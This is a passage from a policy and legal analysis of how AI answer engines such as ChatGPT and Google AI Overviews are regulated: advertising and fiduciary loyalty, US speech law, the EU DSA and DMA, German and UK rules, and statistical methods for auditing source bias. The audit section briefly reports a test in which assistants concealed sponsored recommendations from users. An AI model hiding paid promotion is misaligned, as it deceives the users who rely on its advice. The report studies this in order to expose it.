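Enforcement would need more than individual lawsuits, because few users would sue over €10. Fiduciary law helps by letting a court take the disloyal agent's whole profit, €16.50 in this case, even though the user lost less. But if users discovered and pursued only one breach in ten, the operator would expect to repay an average of €1.65 per booking and keep €14.85. A regulator that could act for all affected users, or impose penalties above the profit, would raise the operator's expected payment.

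### The advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, reported that the service had over 100,000 advertisers and reached 89 countries.

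OpenAI's promise that ads will not influence answers dates from January, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not accept money to change what ChatGPT says, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) calls this principle "answer independence" and says the company puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT cannot see the ads by default.

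In the hotel example, ChatGPT would have to recommend the €100 hotel under these rules, but could show a labelled ad for the €110 hotel underneath. A fiduciary rule that permitted any advertising would probably permit this, because the operator has given its honest advice and the ad is not presented as part of it.

OpenAI does not put the user first when it fills the ad space itself. In February it wrote that if several advertisers competed, it would show the most relevant ad first. On its current help page, it says that it considers both relevance and the advertisers' bids. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the system as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a simple auction of this kind, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score. For example, with invented numbers, a hotel with a relevance of 0.8 bids €2 and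 scores 1.6, and one with a relevance of 0.5 bids €4 and scores 2.0. The less relevant hotel wins and pays €3.20, the bid at which its score would equal its rival's (1.6 divided by 0.5). This is normal for an advertising business, but an adviser could not choose recommendations this way.

OpenAI's use of conversations to select ads raises a question of confidentiality. Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, not users' chats, memories or personal details. OpenAI tells them they can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products might be relevant. Using past chats to select ads keeps the information inside the company, but loyalty also forbids an agent to use a client's confidences for its own profit without consent. Users can turn off personalisation, but the current conversation will still influence which ads they see. They can avoid ads altogether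 by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer messages and features on the free one.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a language model that receives billions of personal questions can reliably recognise the sensitive topics that OpenAI promises to keep free of ads. The topics OpenAI names do not include personal finance, and some financial companies may advertise. Lenders could therefore want to target someone who asks how to pay off a debt, which is close to the situation in which Erickson would require disclosure.

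Answer independence also does not rule out every influence of money on the text. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to steer conversations towards shopping, creating more space for ads, without letting advertisers influence any answer. It says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but users cannot check this. In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures do not rule out bias, because users who do not notice a bias will keep trusting the assistant.

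Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that OpenAI matches ads to queries written by its software, which even advertisers cannot see. Hiding these queries protects users' privacy but makes it harder for outsiders to find out why an ad appeared. However, the EU requires the largest services to keep a public register of their ads. In November, OpenAI also signed deals with two advertising technology firms whose software lets advertisers bid for unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

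These promises differ from a fiduciary duty mainly in that OpenAI can change them, as it changed its description of how it ranks ads. A regulator can punish a company for breaking a promise that is still in force, but not usually for withdrawing one openly. A statute could make answer independence a duty for all operators and go further for some users. Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*. OpenAI already shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

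### Loyalty and the First Amendment

An American statute imposing these duties would regulate what an assistant tells people, so operators would challenge it as a restriction on speech. States could once plausibly reply that professional advice to a client deserves less protection than speech to the public. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a case about pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court refused to recognise professional speech as a separate category, because a state could then weaken a group's right to speak simply by requiring a licence. A legislature therefore could not reduce an operator's rights by declaring assistants to be licensed advisers.

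The Court left two exceptions. States may require professionals to disclose plain facts about their services, and they may regulate professional conduct in ways that burden speech only incidentally, as malpractice law does. Colorado relied on the exception for conduct to defend its conversion therapy ban in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Both lower courts agreed with the state, according to Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. But on 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court treated the counsellor's talk as speech and reversed them. The vote was eight to one, with Justice Jackson dissenting, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar*.

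The majority said it was dealing only with bans on treatments that consist entirely of speech, as Bloomberg Law's critical commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* acknowledges. That limit does not help a state much here, since an assistant's advice usually consists entirely of words. It might help with an assistant that also books the room or moves the user's money.

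The Colorado law barred counsellors from helping a client pursue a particular goal, whereas a ban on undisclosed commissions would let the assistant recommend either hotel and would apply whichever it preferred. Older cases about investment advice support this kind of rule. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an adviser bought shares shortly before recommending them to about 5,000 newsletter subscribers, and sold them after the price rose. The Supreme Court held that the regulator could seek an order forcing the adviser to disclose the practice, without proving that the advice was bad or that any subscriber had lost money.

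*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) suggests where such duties should stop. Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions but continued to publish newsletters about shares. The Court held that the registration statute did not cover newsletters that gave all readers the same advice, and noted no proof that Lowe had used his to promote shares he had an interest in. Justice White's concurrence distinguished people who take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgement for that client from people who address the public. A list of Lisbon hotels that every user receives is closer to the newsletter, while an answer that draws on a user's budget, health and past trips is closer to the work of a client's adviser.

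Personalisation would therefore weaken an operator's position, because it strengthens the argument that the operator is an adviser and, under Judge Davila's reasoning in San Jose, weakens the argument that the selection expresses the operator's own views. A statute that applied only to personalised recommendations would be supported by both points, but it would not cover paid recommendations that the assistant gives to everyone. General rules on deceptive advertising could cover some of those.

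The duties become harder to defend as they shift from regulating the operator's finances to regulating the content of its advice. A requirement to disclose a commission fits the lenient test for factual disclosures. A ban on commissions regulates a payment, as laws against kickbacks do, and would have a good chance of being upheld if the legislature had evidence that commissions distort advice. A duty to warn about material risks would resemble malpractice law if it required only ordinary care, but if the state specified which warnings to give, an operator would cite *Chiles* to challenge it. A law that required assistants to challenge users' political opinions for their own good would almost certainly fail, because the state would be deciding what people should hear.

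## How Europe regulates the service without choosing a model

European law can impose duties on an answer engine without settling whether its operator is a publisher, a common carrier or a fiduciary. The duties depend mainly on how many people use the service or how much market power its operator has. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online intermediaries, bases them on the number of users. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest services, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held that status before.

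### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

A search engine qualifies for designation once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission relied on the companies' own figures. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, up from 120.4 million in October 2025. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method behind them. However, OpenAI would have had to overcount by a factor of three and a half to change the result.

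The legal definition was more open to argument. Article 3(j) of the DSA, which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* sets out in full, describes an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject. The service must return results but may do so "in any format", which could include a written answer. In a two-sentence explanation of its decision, the European Commission said that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

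The Commission had not published the decision two days later, according to *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026). Mast, a media law researcher in Hamburg, thinks the classification is defensible because of the words "in any format" and because many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. He expects other chatbots with search functions to be classified the same way once they have enough users.

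The requirement that the service be an "intermediary" is harder to meet. The DSA recognises services that transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, the law professor Joan Barata objected that ChatGPT seems to fit none of these categories. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) replies that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' feedback. That reply is weak, because the stored feedback is not the information ChatGPT gives users in its answers. Mast concedes that the DSA's drafters had other people's content in mind and that some of its rules will fit a chatbot badly. OpenAI may have little interest in arguing that ChatGPT is not an intermediary, because it has reported to the Commission as a search engine since 2024.

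The Commission could also have tried to classify ChatGPT as a platform, like Facebook. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this would have helped OpenAI. EU law generally does not hold platforms liable for user content they do not know is illegal, and the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are someone else's material. The search engine label makes that harder for OpenAI to argue, and the Munich court has already refused Google the DSA's liability protection for an AI Overview.

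It is still unclear whether the designation covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Stan cites an example from Politico: a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. The paper also argues that the chat function could be included, because a designated service must assess risks from its "related systems" and the model that chats is closely related to the search function.

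Practical considerations also support that argument. ChatGPT automatically determines whether to search, so if the DSA covered only answers that used search, two users could ask the same question and only one would get a covered answer. OpenAI could also reduce its obligations by making ChatGPT search less often. Users would then get more answers without links, and those answers would receive the least scrutiny.

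An answer engine raises fewer problems when it is part of a service already designated under the DSA. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are covered as part of Google Search. A Commission source made a similar distinction in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, saying the conclusion would have been different for ChatGPT if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

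Reports differ on when OpenAI's new duties begin. PPC Land gives the end of December 2026, and *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November. The Commission's announcement allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", so in early December 2026 ChatGPT was still subject only to the lighter duties that apply to every search engine. Missing the deadline would not trigger an automatic penalty, as Mast points out, but the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

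### What the duties can change in an answer

The DSA's duties work indirectly, by requiring the operator to examine its own system and show the results to outsiders. None of them entitles a website to a place in an answer.

| Duty | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Make OpenAI study which kinds of source ChatGPT cites and omits | Give any source a right to appear |
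| Mitigation (Article 35) | Make OpenAI change a selection system that creates a serious risk | Set a fixed list of sources or opinions to include |
| Audit (Article 37) | Expose a safeguard that exists only on paper | Correct an individual answer |
| Advertisement register (Article 39) | Show who paid for ads next to answers | Show which companies the answer left out |
| Researcher access (Article 40) | Reveal pages that the engine read but did not cite | Oblige OpenAI to act on the findings |

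OpenAI must assess "systemic risks" by the date the duties begin, once a year after that, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks listed in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights, including "the freedom and pluralism of the media" and a high level of consumer protection. The assessment must consider how the company's algorithms, advertising systems and use of data affect each risk. Steering large numbers of households towards expensive internet providers could therefore belong in the assessment, even if every sentence in the answers was true.

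Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that OpenAI must examine how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects publishers' visibility. Verfassungsblog cites a Reuters Institute finding that publishers expect search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, and a TollBit estimate that people click through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. Neither figure should be the basis of a risk assessment, because the first is only an expectation and TollBit sells tools for charging AI crawlers. OpenAI has better evidence in its own records. Even if those records showed a large loss, Article 34 would not require OpenAI to pay publishers, since payment is a matter for copyright law.

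Once OpenAI has identified a risk, it must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. If it finds, for example, that three national newspapers receive 70% of the citations in ChatGPT's answers about German politics, it could retrieve more regional papers, display more links or tell users how narrow the selection is. The act suggests such measures but lets the operator choose among them. The Commission can reject a measure as inadequate. If it finds a breach, it asks the operator for a plan and decides whether the plan is sufficient. Even in a public health or security crisis, when the Commission can demand action at short notice, the text published by the Council of the European Union leaves the choice of specific measures to the operator.

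One measure on the list deals directly with AI-generated material, but it covers only images, audio and video that could pass for real, so it would not require ChatGPT to label a doubtful paragraph.

An outside auditor then checks at least once a year whether OpenAI has complied with its duties. OpenAI pays for the audit and chooses the auditor. The auditor must not have sold OpenAI related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", OpenAI has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify its refusal. It must publish the audit, the risk assessment and its measures within three months of receiving the audit report, though it can remove confidential material. If the first audit takes the full year, the public might not see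 OpenAI's first risk assessment until around April 2028.

The advertisement register will give outsiders information much sooner. ChatGPT began showing ads in 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). For each ad, OpenAI will have to publish the content, the advertiser, who paid, when it ran and how many people it reached. If the ad targeted particular groups, the entry must also give the main criteria used to target them. Each entry must stay online for a year after the ad last appears.

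Olaizola Rosenblat wants those criteria to include the "context hints" that advertisers give OpenAI. Publishing them would show whether a lender had asked to reach people who were discussing debt. OpenAI could object that the hints describe conversations rather than groups of people. She thinks the Commission could settle this in guidelines, but Article 39 authorises guidelines only on the register's "structure, organisation and functionalities", so OpenAI might challenge the guidelines too. The commission a hotel pays on bookings could also stay out of the register, because the DSA counts information as an advertisement only if someone pays specifically to promote it.

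The act also restricts personalisation. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, Article 38 requires the largest search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not profile the user. She suggests that OpenAI might comply by letting people turn off ChatGPT's memory and use temporary chats. But a person can reveal their job, health and politics within a single conversation, and the model will use all of it in its next answer. A rule that banned this would stop the assistant from using what the user had just asked for. A drafter could instead require the assistant to ignore such details when it selects news sources but let it use them to interpret the question.

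Researchers can get data in two ways. Under Article 40(12), independent researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can study publicly accessible data on the service. This helps less with a chatbot than with a social network, because conversations are private. Article 40(4) gives access to internal data, but only to researchers whom a national regulator has approved for a specific project on systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The operator has 15 days to ask for changes to a request if it lacks the data, or if access would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

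AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated systems, is using the second route to investigate Google. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it wants to find out whether AI Overviews undermine media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites. Google's internal data could show which sites lost visits when an overview appeared, across far more searches than a browser extension can record. Early results from this route are discouraging. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that six were withdrawn, although the detailed rules had applied only since October.

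In May 2026, the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for a poor assessment of the risks from illegal products, two years after designating it. On the same timeline, a case against ChatGPT would end in the summer of 2028. It would probably be harder to prove, because a regulator can buy a toy and test whether it is dangerous but has no such test for whether a set of answers contains too few newspapers.

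### Rules on fair treatment

The DSA does not require an answer engine to treat sources or competitors equally, but the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) comes closer. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers, and it has applied to Google Search since March 2024. Article 6(5) bars Google from ranking its own products more favourably than similar products from others, and requires its ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

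The act's definition of ranking covers a result shown on its own, whatever technology presents it. The ban therefore seems to apply to an AI Overview that recommends Google Flights over a rival with lower fares. In March 2025 the Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, ordinary results pages broke the ban by favouring Google's own services, including shopping and travel. In November 2025 it began a separate investigation into whether Google unfairly demotes news sites that carry content from commercial partners.

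It is less clear how the ban treats the overview itself. If an overview is a separate product that competes with publishers, placing it above their links could be self-preferencing, even if its contents are fair. If it is only a new format for search results, as the Berlin court thought in the perfume case, only the products it recommends matter under the ban.

ChatGPT is outside the DMA for now. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that the DSA designation makes it easier to imagine OpenAI as a gatekeeper, since the DMA also covers search engines. But the DMA's test is stricter. A company normally needs very large revenues or market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year for three years running. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, so the service cannot yet have met the three-year requirement, though the Commission can also designate a company after a market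 investigation. The DMA lists virtual assistants as a separate category, so an assistant that books hotels or controls other apps might qualify even if its search function did not.

Until then, OpenAI stands to benefit from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals, which applies the common carrier model to Google as a supplier. Search Engine Journal reports that a chatbot with search functions can qualify for the data if it meets the DMA's definition of a search engine.

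The Commission is also using ordinary competition law. On 9 December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google abuses its dominance by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment. The Commission is also concerned that publishers cannot refuse this use without losing their place in Google Search. The case has no legal deadline, and opening it does not imply that Google broke the law. If the Commission succeeds, publishers would gain bargaining power over the use of their articles. Google could then pay them or answer from other sources.

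Of these rules, only Germany's was written specifically to protect journalism from biased selection. Its Media State Treaty, an agreement among the 16 federal states, has applied since November 2020 to "media intermediaries" with at least a million monthly users in Germany. They must publish, in understandable language, the main criteria by which they select and present content and how much weight each has. An intermediary with especially strong influence over the visibility of journalism may not discriminate against a publication. It discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if it uses criteria that unfairly hinder the publication.

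OpenAI, for example, has had a licensing deal with the German publisher Axel Springer since 2023. If ChatGPT promised to prefer original reporting but regularly cited Axel Springer's rewritten versions ahead of the newspapers that broke the stories, those newspapers could complain to a state media authority. The authority can act on its own initiative only in obvious cases. Users and broadband companies have no right to complain under this rule, because it protects only journalism.

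The treaty may not cover a written answer. It defines an intermediary as a service that gathers and presents other people's journalism without combining it into an offering of its own. A page of links fits this definition, but an answer that merges four articles into one paragraph may not. Jurisdiction is also a problem, because Google and OpenAI both run their European services from Ireland. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in another member state. Germany can argue that the directive behind that ruling allows national measures to defend media pluralism.

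Competition law has stopped one attempt by the German state to influence search results. The federal health ministry had agreed with Google that boxes above the results for various diseases would show information from the ministry's portal. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, sued, and in February 2021 a Munich court halted the arrangement as a restriction of competition. NetDoktor did not have to show that the ministry's information was wrong. A government that makes a private agreement for assistants to promote official advice could face the same challenge.

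Britain, outside the EU, sets rules for one company at a time. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA impose requirements on Google's conduct. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, and OpenAI has no such status. The CMA's order of June 2026 lets publishers keep their search content out of Google's generative AI. In January 2026 the CMA had also proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI features, and to give businesses an effective way to complain.

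An opt-out protects a publisher's control over its work better than it protects its income. If ten newspapers report the same council vote and nine opt out, Google can still write its overview from the tenth. The nine lose any chance of a citation, and the overview may still keep readers from scrolling down to their links. Opting out works only if most publishers with the same information do it, or if a publisher has news that nobody else can supply.

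The differences between these rules show up in two complaints about an AI Overview:

| Rule | It recommends Google Flights over a cheaper rival | It stops citing a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| DMA | Probably a breach | A breach only if Google's ranking conditions are unfair |
| EU investigation into publishers' content | Not relevant | Concerns the terms on which Google uses articles, not who gets cited |
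| German treaty | Not relevant, since a travel site is not journalism | A possible breach, if the treaty covers overviews |
| UK requirements | Within the fair ranking proposal of January 2026 | The publisher order lets the paper leave, but gives it no right to appear |

If ChatGPT gave the same two answers, only the German treaty would offer a possible claim.

### Objections to the European approach

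Critics object that nobody can tell in advance what risk duties require. The DSA does not define "systemic", and it lists rights and public interests without saying how to weigh them against each other. Suppose two engines each write 1,000 answers with three news citations per answer. One always cites the same three respected newspapers, which disagree with each other. The other cites 30 outlets 100 times each, but gives every user the outlets closest to that user's politics. Article 34 does not specify whether pluralism means variety in what each person reads, which the first engine serves better, or variety in the press, which the second serves better.

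The usual argument for flexible wording is that precise rules would have become obsolete. The DSA was written before ChatGPT existed, and a list of duties for pages of links would not have covered it. Flexible wording also lets an operator choose the cheapest measure that works. These are good reasons to keep the duty broad, but the Commission could still say how it will measure pluralism. Article 35 allows it to publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation, and a stated baseline would let OpenAI know when it had done enough.

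A more serious objection is that vague duties give officials influence over lawful speech. Under the DSA's preamble, the largest services should consider misleading content even when it is legal. An operator that wants to avoid a fine of 6% of turnover has reason to guess what the Commission would like. The safest choice may be to have the assistant say less, as Google already does when it withholds overviews on political subjects. The Commission is also a political body. Verfassungsblog, which supported the designation, calls the lack of an independent enforcer the DSA's central weakness, since the same institution investigates American companies and negotiates trade with a US government that objects to those investigations.

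Defenders can point out that Article 34 also protects freedom of expression, so an assistant that refused to discuss elections would create a risk that its operator had to assess. Operators can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine. But these safeguards are much weaker when an official privately expresses concern and a company adjusts its model without a formal decision. Publishing officials' informal requests would help, as would the independent oversight that Verfassungsblog proposes. An American state that copied Article 34 would have a further problem, because the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* treated a duty to report on disinformation as compelled speech.

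Compliance costs may also favour the largest companies. Verfassungsblog cites two estimates of the cost to a single large platform. The research arm of a technology industry association puts it at $150 million, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, puts it at €260 million a year. Verfassungsblog also cites research finding that profits fell by 12.1% at small IT companies and by 4.6% at large ones after the EU introduced its data protection law.

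The comparison with data protection law is imperfect because that law applies to almost every business, while the DSA's heaviest duties start at 45 million users. A small answer engine is exempt from them and can compete with ChatGPT at lower cost, but it loses that exemption if it grows to the threshold. If compliance really cost €260 million a year whatever the size of the service, that would be €1.63 for each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users, but €5.78 for each user of a rival that had just reached the threshold. The EU limits its own supervisory fee to 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, but it has no similar limit on the cost of audits and assessments. Phasing in those duties between, for example, 45 and 90 million users would reduce the cost of growing past the threshold without exempting the services that reach the most people.

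## Proving that an assistant promoted or buried something

To show that an assistant promotes or omits something, a regulator or claimant needs many answers, a baseline to compare them with, and a sound test of the difference. A company that believes an assistant has buried it usually starts with a screenshot. A screenshot can prove that the assistant made a false statement, but not that it showed favouritism, because the same question may bring up different products and links a few minutes later.

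### What each model needs proved

| Model | What the claimant must prove | Most useful evidence | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A false and damaging statement | The saved answer and the pages it cites | Whether the statement is false, and who was at fault |
| Common carrier | Unequal treatment of like sources | Citation rates for comparable sources across many prompts | Whether the sources are really alike |
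| Fiduciary | A conflict of interest that shaped the answer | Payment records, and answers with and without the payment | Whether the payment made a difference |

Under the publisher model, one answer can be enough to prove a claim, so statistics matter mainly when the operator says it cannot reproduce that answer. Suppose a false accusation appears in 2% of answers to a question. Someone who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An operator that tries a complainant's query a few times without seeing the accusation therefore has little evidence that the assistant doesn't make it.

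A common carrier claim can fail if the claimant overlooks a relevant difference between the sources. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, although Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews regularly used them. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, the crawler setting that controls whether Gemini may use a site's content, so the apparent exclusion followed the publishers' own instructions.

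Sites that block Google-Extended also appeared less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary search results, even though Google says the setting does not affect overviews. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for each site's popularity and subject. This is closer to the evidence a common carrier claim needs, although sites that block Google-Extended may differ from others in other ways, such as having paywalls.

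A fiduciary claim needs payment records to show that the operator had a conflict of interest and tests to show that the assistant's answers were skewed, since neither kind of evidence can establish both. A strict version of the duty would require only the records. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not it causes harm, and that correcting the system's behaviour leaves the conflict in place. On that view, an operator could be in breach even if its assistant's answers passed every test.

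### Running the test

The tester should choose a baseline before seeing any results, because the choice can reverse the finding. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.62 for everything on the first page of results. In the comparison with only the first three results, however, the overviews scored slightly lower, at 0.74 against 0.75. Other possible baselines are the pages the engine retrieved, a rival assistant, or the same assistant before some change.

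Matched prompts differ only in the factor under test, such as whether the question names the operator's product or a competitor's. Even small differences in wording can change which sources an overview lists. Grossman and colleagues measured the similarity of these source lists on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The similarity was 0.69 for two identical queries but fell to 0.49 after edits such as changing "what is" to "what's".

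Results also depend on the subject of the queries. Xu and colleagues saw overviews on 7.5% of trending political queries, while Grossman and colleagues saw them on 93.8% of questions about what a named politician is known for. By choosing between these sets, a tester could make it look as though Google rarely or almost always shows overviews on politics. Taking prompts from real users reduces this problem. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, drew 117 product questions from public collections of chatbot conversations and kept the original spelling.

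Researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search three times. On average, two ChatGPT runs of the same question shared only 18% of their recommended products, partly because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, describes each answer as "one draw from a distribution" and recommends including the variation between runs in the stated uncertainty.

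The tester should also fix the date, place, language, device and account. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh, logged-out browser session for each chatbot question and connected through home internet addresses in the Netherlands. In Grossman and colleagues' data, an overview's sources changed considerably between a phone and a desktop computer but barely changed between New Jersey and Texas. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found little overlap between the sites Google's overviews displayed for matching questions in Chinese and English.

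Many researchers send prompts through the companies' programming interfaces, as Chen and Koudas did, because it is easier and they can specify the model. But the results are poor evidence of what consumers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to ChatGPT's website and its programming interface moments apart, and on average the two shared only 12% of the websites they displayed. For Gemini the figure was 15%. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap, but a court deciding what consumers saw should want evidence from the consumer product.

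Collecting that evidence automatically carries some legal risk. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that many platforms' terms of service prohibit automated access, and that evading technical barriers can also breach American computer fraud law. American courts have been more lenient about collecting public data without logging in. Testers therefore have legal and practical reasons to use logged-out sessions, although these reveal the least about personalisation.

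Once the answers are collected, someone has to code them, for example as "recommends the operator's product" or "does not". At least two people should code a sample independently, without knowing which condition each answer came from. A language model can then code the rest if its coding of the sample agrees with theirs. Xu and colleagues checked 100 of their model's verdicts against two human coders, and 98 matched.

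Skipping this check can badly distort a study's results. *Just Ask for a Table* describes two errors that occurred when Maier and colleagues repeated an earlier test of sponsored recommendations. The model that judged the answers kept running out of space before it reached a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. In another part of the test, the judge counted the word "sponsoring" in the assistant's hidden reasoning as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealed sponsorship was 3% instead of roughly 96%.

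### A worked example

Suppose a hotel review site complains that an assistant has cited it less since the assistant's operator began selling hotel bookings. A regulator has 400 of the assistant's answers to hotel questions from before the sales began and 400 from after. The assistant cited the site in 120 of the earlier answers (30%) and 88 of the later ones (22%).

The standard error measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance. If all 800 answers are independent, it is the square root of (0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) + (0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 400), or about 3.1 points. Dividing the 8-point difference by 3.1 gives a z of about 2.6. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear about once in 100 tests. Analysts usually call a result statistically significant when z exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to one test in 20.

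Now suppose the regulator wrote 40 prompts for the first period and a different 40 for the second, and ran each prompt ten times. The ten runs use the same wording and tend to retrieve the same pages, so their results are similar. The within-prompt correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if one run's result doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if every run of a prompt gives the same result.

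With a correlation of 0.3, the repetition multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, a factor called the design effect. The standard error grows by the square root of 3.7, from 3.1 to 5.9 points, and z falls to about 1.35. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 18 out of 100 tests. The 400 answers in each period contain only as much information as 108 independent ones.

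Repeated runs mislead because they make a small sample of questions look like a large one, much as asking 40 people the same thing ten times is not a survey of 400 people. The regulator could have learned more from the same number of answers by writing more prompts:

| Prompts and runs per period | Design effect | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 run each | 1.0 | 3.1 points | 2.6 |
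| 200 prompts, 2 runs each | 1.3 | 3.5 points | 2.3 |
| 100 prompts, 4 runs each | 1.9 | 4.3 points | 1.9 |
| 40 prompts, 10 runs each | 3.7 | 5.9 points | 1.35 |

Running the 40 prompts more often would hardly help. Even with unlimited runs, z would not rise above about 1.5, because it would still be uncertain whether those 40 prompts represent hotel questions in general. The regulator does need some repetition to estimate the correlation.

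Using the same 40 prompts in both periods would make a change much easier to detect. Prompts that often led to the review site before the launch will tend to do so afterwards, so comparing each prompt with itself removes much of the variation between prompts. If the prompts' citation rates in the two periods had a correlation of 0.8, z would recover to about 2.3.

A z of 1.35 does not clear the operator. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of almost 20 points to a rise of nearly 4, so the data are compatible with serious harm to the site and with none. Even a z of 2.6 would not prove that the launch caused the fall, because the operator may have updated its model in the same month. A restaurant review site would be a useful comparison because the operator does not compete with it. If that site's citations also fell by 8 points, the bookings business is probably not the explanation.

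The regulator should also name the source it is investigating before running the test. Someone who runs independent tests on 20 sources that the assistant treats fairly has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

### Accuracy of news answers and AI Overviews

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC, is one of the largest international tests of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. The most common was sourcing (31% of answers), such as a link that did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy appeared in 20% of answers and with missing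 context in 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, and the other three in 30% to 37%.

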